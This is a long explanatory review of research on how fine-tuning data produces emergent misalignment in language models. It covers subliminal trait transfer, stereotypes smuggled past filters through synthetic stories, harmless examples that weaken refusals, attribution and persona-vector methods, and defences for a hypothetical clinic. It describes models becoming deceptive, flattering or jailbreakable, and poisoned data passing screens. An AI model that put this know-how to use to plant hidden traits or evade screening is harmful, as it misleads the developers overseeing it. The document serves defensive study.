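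### Why doesn't the model stay bad on one subject?

Suppose every example in a dataset is bad financial advice. A model could fit the examples by learning to give bad advice in general, or only about money. Both behaviours fit equally well because the dataset contains no good advice on other subjects. The narrower behaviour requires an extra condition, which may make it harder to learn.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and others tested this idea earlier in 2026 and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by how efficient and stable each was. Zhang's team then looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with different patterns of learning-rate changes, hoping to reach different solutions. No run learned the financial data equally well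 while staying noticeably safer on other subjects. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare, since it covers one model, one dataset and one search method.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The activations for unrelated questions had moved in much the same direction as those for the training questions. This resembles the link between engineers and surgeons in the toy example.

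The three explanations are compatible. A malicious character may be the general solution that is easy to learn, and the intent behind the examples may determine which character the training strengthens. Most of the experiments support one explanation without counting against the others.

### Does human-written data have the same effect?

Language models generated nearly all the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, often under instructions to write bad answers. Real company records are written mostly by people, and this difference matters a good deal when judging the risk of causing emergent misalignment by accident.

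Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model made from them did. Either the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing must therefore have mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which.

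Another result suggests that the format matters more. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and trained models on either the most popular or the least popular human answer to each. The unpopular answers caused broad misalignment. The popular ones caused less, but bad content can hardly explain why they caused any. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that human-written data made models broadly misaligned only if fine-tuning also made them slightly incoherent or they were already slightly misaligned before it.

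Human-written data can evidently cause some misalignment, but none of these experiments shows as clear an effect as those with machine-written datasets. For now, the greatest accidental risk probably comes from a dataset of consistently bad answers from another model, such as the output of a faulty automatic pipeline.

### How reliable are the percentages?

Most of these rates are based on a handful of questions and another language model's judgement. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dickson, which found that the rate depends heavily on the format of the response.

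In *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers under different rules. A model trained on bad legal advice had a misalignment rate of 27% if only answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42% if a score of exactly 30 also counted. The gap is wide because the judge often gives exactly 30. Averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability, removes the gap and gives 33% under either rule. Betley and colleagues had already used that kind of average, so this criticism doesn't apply to their 20%.

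The choice of judge is harder to correct for. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers under the same rule with two judges, and got a rate of 3.7% with GPT-4o mini and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable unless the gap between the rates is very large.

The same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets. One expressed unpopular tastes in things like art and music, and the other gave correct answers that mentioned excrement. Of the coherent answers to Betley's questions, 5.9% were misaligned after the first dataset and 4.5% after the second. An earlier study had reported only 4.0% after insecure code, so rates this low don't show that harmful content was the cause. The results from the harmless datasets can't explain the rates above 20% that Vetter's team got from the same Llama model, or the near-zero rates after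 good advice. Strange data, or some loss of earlier training, probably adds a few percentage points to the effect of harmful content.

Rao and colleagues found a different kind of error when they trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and it stayed well behaved when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and superficial. Since they reproduced the effect, their results cast more doubt on claims of quick, lasting recovery than on emergent misalignment itself.

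### The EMERGE benchmark

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to try to fix these problems. Three of them also worked on the critique by Gupta's group. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings, then tested them on 3,202 questions instead of eight. The questions cover eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery (agreeing with users who are wrong) and help with dangerous weapons.

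For each dataset, the evaluation left out questions on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't score as misaligned merely for giving more of it. Twelve of the datasets, all except insecure code, had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on the controls scored near zero for misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the results.

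The score for each behaviour is:

score = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

Suppose a model gave deceptive answers to 10% of the questions before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. Its score would be 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 0.33, because the rate rose a third of the way from 10% to 100%. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means an improvement. The division makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it also gives the same rise a higher score if the behaviour was already common. Deception started at between 46% and 70%, and a 17-point rise from 60% to 77% would score 0.43.

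These are the averages over the 13 datasets, with two of the behaviours shown separately:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 |
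| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 |

Larger models were not consistently worse, unlike in Betley's comparison of OpenAI models. Ministral's high score may partly reflect general damage, since the model also lost nearly 7 points on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

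The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 than on the other models because of its design. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 relate words to one another through a different mechanism, which the team's LoRA add-ons didn't modify.

Another of their results supports this. Two of the datasets trained models directly to flatter users or to make things up. On test questions about subjects missing from the training data, Ministral scored 0.675 for flattery and 0.995 for making things up, while Qwen3.8 scored about zero for both. Gemma 4 barely picked up either behaviour. A model that doesn't learn the bad behaviour in its training data can hardly show it on other subjects, so these low scores don't show that newer models are safer to fine-tune. More thorough fine-tuning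 might give a different result.

The researchers also asked all 104 fine-tuned models Betley's eight questions. A model's rate of misaligned answers predicted its average EMERGE score fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The eight questions missed changes in behaviour after training on two of the datasets. After training on insecure code, the average rate across the eight models was 0.00, yet discrimination, measured with questions from the BBQ stereotyping test described earlier, rose by 0.18 on the EMERGE scale. After training on bad answers to maths questions, the rate was again 0.00, but deception rose by 0.31. That doesn't necessarily mean the models had become malicious. The deception questions put pressure on a model to deny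 a fact, and a model trained on bad maths answers may just have become more likely to write something false.

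## Can the responsible examples be found when the data looks clean?

Researchers can only partly identify the responsible examples. They can rank the examples in a dataset by how much each seems to contribute to a behaviour, and removing the top-ranked examples often weakens the behaviour without ending it. Reading the data is less reliable, because a dataset can change a model in ways that a reader can't see in any single example.

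### Traits hidden in numbers

The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A researcher gives a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats. The teacher then answers requests unrelated to cats, such as continuing a list of random numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a "student" model on those answers, then asks the student for its favourite animal.

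Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran a version of this with 100,000 number sequences per teacher. Their original model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%. Students of a teacher that hated cats reached 39%, so the numbers had passed on the subject without the attitude. (For the colour crimson, the attitude did matter.)

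The effect extended to images. The base model in this experiment is also used in an image generator to process the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with a student model, the generator drew the student's favourite animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often on prompts that didn't specify an animal. Favourite colours and art styles hardly showed up.

Numbers can pass a preference from one model to another because a model computes all its outputs from the same weights. Amjith and colleagues cite a finding that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raised its probability of "087". A teacher model that favors owls may therefore write certain numbers slightly more often, and a student model that trains on those numbers becomes slightly more likely to write "owl". This should work best when both models have the same accidental links between words and numbers, which they do if they started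 as the same base model.

Cloud's team found no transfer between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked harder, using thousands of training runs on small models. They counted a run as a success if the student liked the target animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
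|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. Some of the strongest transfers between unrelated models also came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

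The fine-tuning method LoRA can't be the only cause of subliminal learning, because Tang and colleagues also got the effect when they trained all the weights. A 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA in its title, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The same-model case is common, since a company may well use one copy of a model to write training data for another. Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

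### Biased stories that never mention the group

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the South Korean university KAIST, tested whether prejudice can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats.

They made a teacher misaligned by training it on reckless sports advice, then told it to assume a stereotype, such as that men are naturally better leaders, while it did creative writing. Software discarded every text that mentioned the target group, and a language model discarded those with subtler references. The researchers fine-tuned students on up to 3,700 of the remaining texts and measured their bias with questions from BBQ. They did the same with program code. These are the average increases in the bias score over four stereotypes:

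| Student | After creative writing | After code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

Each figure is the highest the student reached during training, so it overstates the effect. But after exactly three passes through the stories, Llama's score was still up by 21.6 points. Stories from an ordinary teacher with no stereotype in its instructions raised the score by only 0.9, and stories from the misaligned teacher without a stereotype raised it by 4.7. The stories must therefore have contained some trace of the stereotype that the filters missed.

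It's less clear that the stories taught the students anything new. In a separate test of free writing, training Llama on stories written under three stereotypes raised the share of its responses that GPT-4o judged biased by 26 to 62 percentage points. Stories written under opposite claims, such as that Black people are academic, changed that share by less than 5 points. Cho and colleagues argue that the data injected the bias, because it grew mainly against the targeted group. But the weak effect of the opposite claims suggests that the stories may mostly have strengthened prejudices already in the base model.

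The method depends on several conditions that a company would have to be quite unlucky to reproduce by chance. Stories from a teacher without the reckless sports training lowered the students' bias. Maths data had no real effect, probably because a worked solution leaves little freedom in how to write it. When Mistral trained on Llama's stories instead of its own teacher's, its bias rose by 6.6 points rather than 19.3, and OLMo's bias fell slightly. Still, a company that buys synthetic text from a stranger has no easy way to rule out all these conditions.

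Anthropic showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

Sometimes the pattern is visible only across the whole collection. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and others showed that individually harmless facts can together imply a persona, which the model then adopts. In one case, as summarised in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they lived in it. A reviewer who checked those facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

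### Testing the dataset as a whole

If a teacher model wrote a dataset under a biased instruction, the dataset as a whole should become more probable when a model is given that instruction. Cho and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much a suspected stereotype raised the probability of each example, then comparing the average with the averages for 20 neutral sentences of the same form. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype.

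The tester has to guess the stereotype first. Hu and colleagues avoid this guesswork by searching for the instruction that makes the dataset most probable. Given number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, their software produced a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats". It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. It even worked on some datasets that had not taught the student model any preference.

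These number experiments had a single hidden instruction to recover. A company's support logs have hundreds of authors and no such instruction, so the search might return nothing useful there. Even when the search works, it describes a fault in the dataset but doesn't identify the examples responsible for it.

### Influence functions and gradients

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a given behaviour. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is far too slow for a large dataset. *LoRIF* (2026) checked just 50 examples this way on a small model, repeating everything with 50 random seeds, and needed 2,550 training runs.

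Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that they estimate how the weights, and then the model's predictions, would shift if one example counted very slightly more in training. Up to a change of sign, the formula is:

influence = g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train)

Here g(train) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and g(test) is the gradient of the loss on the behaviour in question, such as a harmful answer. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change. For a model with billions of weights, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

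Gradient similarity leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. This makes sense because one training step moves the weights by −η × g(train), so the loss on the test answer falls by about η × g(train) · g(test).

Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the gradient for a harmful answer is (2, 1) and the gradient for a refusal of the same request is (2, −1). Three harmless training examples might then score as follows:

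| Training example | Gradient | Product with harmful answer | Product with refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of party games | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A film summary | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A polite apology | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the party games lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.3 and the loss on the refusal by 0.1, which shifts the model towards answering. The film summary's gradient has the largest dot product with the harmful answer's gradient, but training on the summary lowers the loss on the refusal by the same amount. Real software usually scales gradients to the same length first, because short examples otherwise tend to dominate the ranking.

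In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores find the right examples when the answer is known. They removed all the sentences of one kind from a training set, confirmed which abilities the model lost without them, and then checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highest in the full set. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples were of the right kind. The share was at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts about the world.

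Many of the other top-ranked examples were loosely relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most mentioned only Paris or only France. Gradient similarity did worst of the three methods. These were small models in pre-training, so the percentages may not carry over to fine-tuning. Still, someone who wants to know which record taught a model a patient's address should probably start by searching the dataset for the address.

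### A hundred harmless examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used attribution to find harmless examples that weaken refusals. They took ten harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, and scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by the difference in the last column of the table above. They also tried a method that needs less compute, picking the examples whose hidden states (the model's internal representation of a text) most resemble those of harmful examples.

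They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 0%. These are averages over five runs:

| The 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |

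Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples in Alpaca did about as much damage.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, sometimes by adding little more than "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Because the subject matter stayed the same, this is unusually good evidence that the format caused the increase. It also fits the idea that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, since a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with an apology.

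The maths result is harder to generalise. Training on 100 random questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the rate to 41%, but Seth's group found that maths data barely affected four newer models. The two studies used different models and training recipes, so a kind of data that is risky in one set-up may be fairly safe in another.

The rankings can also fail badly. On GSM8K, the examples that the hidden-state method ranked as safest produced a rate of 47.3%, compared with 18.3% for those ranked as most dangerous. When the researchers used gradients but left out the comparison with safe answers, Alpaca's lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than its highest-ranked ones. Nobody could have detected either failure from the scores alone.

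These experiments show that training a model only on certain harmless examples can make it stop refusing harmful requests. Testing whether those examples also cause the damage from a full dataset requires removing them and training on the rest.

### Removing a fifth of the data

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works.

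They started with the insecure-code experiment, to see whether gradients connect the code to the harmful answers that appear after training on it. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of the misaligned models' harmful answers. The measure was AUC, here the chance that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one:

| Model | Before insecure-code training | After |
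|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The method separated insecure programs from secure ones well for Mistral (0.865) but only weakly for Qwen (0.604). Before the training, its results were close to chance for both models, so it could not have warned anyone in advance. Part of the increase may simply reflect familiarity, because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure programs but not on the secure ones, and familiar examples may produce different gradients for that reason alone.

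The filtering experiment is more convincing. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers from another collection. Using a small model and only its last four blocks of layers, this took about an hour on eight data-centre chips. They removed the top-scoring 20%, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned four models on it. An automated attack then added a string of characters to each harmful request to get past the models' refusals. The table gives its success rate, averaged over three runs:

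| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model's safety rating | 20% removed by gradient (SafeTulu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 22%, is Qwen's drop from 47.7% to 37.0%, or about 11 percentage points. The random removals rule out the possibility that any smaller dataset would have helped. Scores on general knowledge, maths and coding mostly held up. The language model, which rated the examples by their content, found little that helped the three smaller models, so the gradients must have reflected something beyond the visible content.

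It is less clear what the filter picked up. It removed about 40% of the examples in two safety-related subsets, including some plain refusals, which is odd for a method meant to find data that weakens refusals. Removing more data didn't help, as the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B went back up to 39.0% with 40% of the data gone. A company would therefore have to find the right amount by trial. Most of the successful attacks still worked with SafeTulu.

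### When every example is bad

Emergent misalignment allows a different test, because the training data can consist entirely of bad advice. Paulo and colleagues used influence functions to test whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained, with 12 runs for each version.

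Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, because the remaining data was more influential on average. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment, with a difference of about 40 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups.

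The ranking was therefore informative, but no small set of examples accounted for the misalignment. A model trained without the worst-ranked fifth of the examples still gave misaligned answers two times out of five. Rankings from one model also worked less well on another, and the researchers could not say what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, though only moderately.

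Other attempts to trace behaviour to training examples have been less successful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight in training.

### Persona vectors

Reddy needed an already misaligned model to compute the insecure-code scores, but researchers can use persona vectors to score data before any fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as deceptiveness. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes one way to compute a vector for deceptiveness, which is to have the model answer questions as deceptive characters, average its hidden states over the answers, and subtract the average for honest characters.

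A text's score is how far its average activations extend in that direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a text with activations of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with (1, −1) scores −0.2. Unlike a gradient score, this only requires running the model on the text, so it takes little compute.

The directions seem to exist well before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pre-training can still steer the finished model.

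Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, apply a similar idea to refusals. They find a direction for compliance and rank training examples by how far they move the model along it. For three models, the ranking separated high-risk from low-risk examples in Alpaca and Dolly. The riskier examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. By contrast, He's method picked out lists and maths, and Reddy's removed examples that were clearly shorter than the rest in six of eleven subsets. Because the methods flag different kinds of examples, a rule such as "remove the lists" can't safely replace testing.

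A high persona score indicates what a text resembles, but not always how training on it will change a model, as Vetter and colleagues found in their experiments with web pages about villains.

### Which evidence counts for most?

Correlation is the weakest evidence that data caused a behaviour. If a model uses slurs after training on a dataset that contains them, the base model may have used them already. Even a sophisticated attribution score is equally weak evidence, because it is only a prediction until somebody tests it by retraining the model.

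A matched control is much better because it can rule out the prompts and fine-tuning itself as causes. It can still mislead when the answers differ in some other way, as they did in length in the experiment by Rao's group.

Varying the amount of bad data strengthens this evidence. If a model leaks an email address steadily more often as the address is repeated more times in the training data, coincidence in a single comparison is no longer a plausible explanation. The experiment also shows roughly how much bad data it takes to change the model's behavior, which a company needs to know before it decides how carefully to clean its data. But more bad data doesn't always have a larger effect. Paulo's group got slightly more misalignment from a random 5% of the bad advice than from all of it.

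For a particular dataset, the strongest evidence comes from removing the suspected examples and retraining from the same base model, because this tests directly whether the model would have behaved that way without them. A fair test compares the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, and repeats both versions with several seeds, since Fraser's group saw differences of nine points from the seed alone.

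Even this test can miss a responsible example. If fifty letters containing the same address together caused the leak, removing one of them will probably change nothing, so the tester has to remove all fifty at once.

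## What can someone do before, during and after fine-tuning?

The most reliable measure is to keep unwanted material out of the training data. Changes to the training itself can limit some of the harm, but they sometimes hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Tests after fine-tuning therefore need to include prompts that resemble the training data.

In one imaginary project, a clinic has 20,000 old letters to patients' family doctors and wants a language model to draft new ones. In another, Karin has twenty photographs of herself and wants an image generator to draw her.

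### Is fine-tuning necessary?

The clinic should first try a prompt containing a few good letters, with software that looks up the patient's record as needed. This keeps patient data out of the model's weights.

Prompting can be enough for quite specialised work, without fine-tuning. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had language models remove identifying details from 100 notes about children with cancer at a Houston hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 details peculiar to the hospital, such as its abbreviation, "TCH", and the names of its buildings. When the prompt described four categories of such details, the model missed only 13. The researchers chose the categories by studying mistakes on the same notes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

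Karin can give a reference photograph to a generator that accepts one. This avoids creating a model file that other people could copy, although the company running the generator receives her photograph.

### How many identifiers does software miss?

If the clinic does fine-tune, it should first remove names, dates, addresses and other identifiers from the letters, so that the model can't memorise them. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested software for this on 3,650 scan and pathology records from NHS hospitals in Oxford. These are some of the miss rates from Oxford and Houston:

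| Tool | Records | Identifiers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed search patterns | Houston | 42.6% |
| TiDE, a purpose-built tool | Houston | 24.1% |
| OpenMed PII, a purpose-built tool | Houston | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Houston | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | Oxford | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | Oxford | 5.0% |

The comparison puts TiDE at a disadvantage because TiDE normally gets a list of each patient's known details. Palacios and colleagues withheld the list because the other tools didn't have one. A clinic has this information and should use it.

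Even the 4% rate left about two identifiers in each Houston note. At two per letter, the clinic's 20,000 letters would still contain about 40,000 identifiers, though many would be less revealing than a patient's name.

Some published miss rates are lower because the researchers counted fewer kinds of identifier. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a study by Wiest and others in which a Llama 3 model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German letters. The researchers counted only the patient's name, birth date, number and address, leaving out dates of care and the names of doctors and institutions. Such details can be enough to identify someone. Palacios and colleagues cite a case in which news reports were enough to pick out 35 of 81 named patients in Washington State hospital records, although the records contained no names or addresses.

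A good overall score for names can also be misleading. Only 31 of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records belonged to patients, and nearly all the rest belonged to staff. *ClinFly* describes a tool for medical reports that missed only 6 of 449 identifiers, but three of those six were the maiden name of a patient's mother. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model left names in only 4 of 3,000 emergency notes, but one of those names was a patient's.

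Human labellers miss identifiers too. The models in Houston removed 414 details that the labellers had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of these agreed that all were identifying. Rechecking the ten notes with the most disagreement raised the number of identifiers in them from 1,531 to 1,758, so the labellers had missed at least 13%. Published miss rates can't include identifiers that both the software and the labellers overlooked.

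The clinic should therefore label a sample of its own letters, add local abbreviations to the software's instructions and measure what the software still misses. In Houston, running the notes through a second model did not improve overall accuracy. If the remaining risk is too high, differential privacy can limit the influence of each letter, but it somewhat reduces quality.

### Consent, duplicates and content

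The clinic also needs a legal basis for training on the letters. A vague clause about improving services may not be enough, as Scatter Lab found with Lee Luda. Karin can consent only for herself, so she should crop her friends out of her pictures.

Hospital systems often hold several versions of the same letter. In experiments by Noor's group, repetition made private details much easier to extract, so the clinic should delete copies and near-copies. Karin should also remove near-identical shots, or the model may learn the sofa in them as part of her.

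A filter for abusive language would find little in the clinic's letters. Wrong or dismissive advice is a bigger concern, and doctors could look for it in a random sample. Gradient filtering can flag other letters to examine, but only retraining can confirm that it flagged the right ones.

Karin should read any captions that software wrote for her, because some of these programs add sexual terms to ordinary pictures. If she uses DreamBooth's second loss term, she should also check the pictures of "a woman" that the base model generates for it. Deleting the sexualised ones would keep her from training the model to continue making them, though nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

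### Which safety examples help?

Letters contain no refusals, so training on them can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The usual remedy is to mix in some harmful requests paired with refusals. *DataRx*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested this with one safety example for every hundred task examples and found that the choice of examples could determine whether the mixture helped or did serious damage.

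They looked for requests that the model handles badly. They gave the model each harmful request, then used its activations to score how strongly its answer and the dataset's answer each resembled a refusal. An example ranks highly if the dataset's answer scores much higher than the model's. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's weaker reply scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24.

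One of the lowest-ranked examples asked how to slip an insect into someone's food. The model refused, but the supposedly safe answer in the dataset helped with the request, so training on it would have taught the model to comply.

The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, the task closest to the clinic's. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
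|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9% | 78.4% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5% | 69.5% | 15.3% | 27.1% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 91.7% | 61.6% | 31.9% | 24.6% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models much less safe, and random examples from Aegis made one of them worse. Selected examples helped every time, but Mistral still answered many harmful requests, so the clinic would do better to start with a safer model.

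Much of the gain may come from simply discarding bad examples. Across all seven tasks, random BeaverTails examples left Llama with an average attack success rate of 59.2%. A simpler method, which kept only refusals of harmful requests and balanced them by topic, brought the rate down to 27.9%, and DataRx reached 13.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 17.2% for the same set-up, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.)

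An older idea is to write safety examples in the style of the user's own data. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found in *Mimicking User Data* that this restored safety better than the alternatives they tried. In Zhang's medical test, this method beat DataRx in two of the six combinations of model and safety dataset. The clinic could combine the two by selecting good refusals and rewriting the requests to look like its own.

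The clinic shouldn't add as many refusals as possible, however. In Zhang's experiments, safer models generally also refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and doctors need answers to some requests like these, such as a question about a fatal dose.

### Limiting the spread of bad behaviour

Suppose some of the clinic's letters contain bad advice that nobody noticed. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop such advice from changing the model's behaviour more widely. The trainer edits the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

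*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included the statement that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to answer in English, still often in capitals.

The loss formula suggests why. A model that would normally answer in English gives a Spanish word a low probability, say 0.01, so the error is large and training changes the weights a lot. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the probability might be 0.95, which leaves little error to correct. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation. They also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code.

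Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports good results in four settings. In one, which used 24,000 persuasive but toxic Reddit replies, asking for mean replies during training made the model less abusive afterwards. But the wording mattered a great deal. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that produced the bad behaviour most strongly before training tended to work best, so the clinic can compare candidates without fine-tuning a model with each one.

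Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the activations instead. Researchers find a direction that represents an unwanted concept, then remove it during training:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the model's activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h · v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Training can't lower the loss by using the removed concept, so the model has to fit the data some other way. The method depends on finding the right direction, which was difficult in Vetter's experiments with harmful features.

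Preventive steering is a related method that adds the unwanted direction during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way themselves. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared it with other methods while training Qwen2.5 7B on harmful medical advice:

| Method | Misaligned answers on general questions | Harmful answers on medical questions |
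|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| 5% ordinary answers, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% ordinary answers, selected | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Penalty for departing from the base model's predictions | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.2% | 29.7% |

They chose ordinary answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under a normal model. They left out refusals because including them had made the trained model less coherent.

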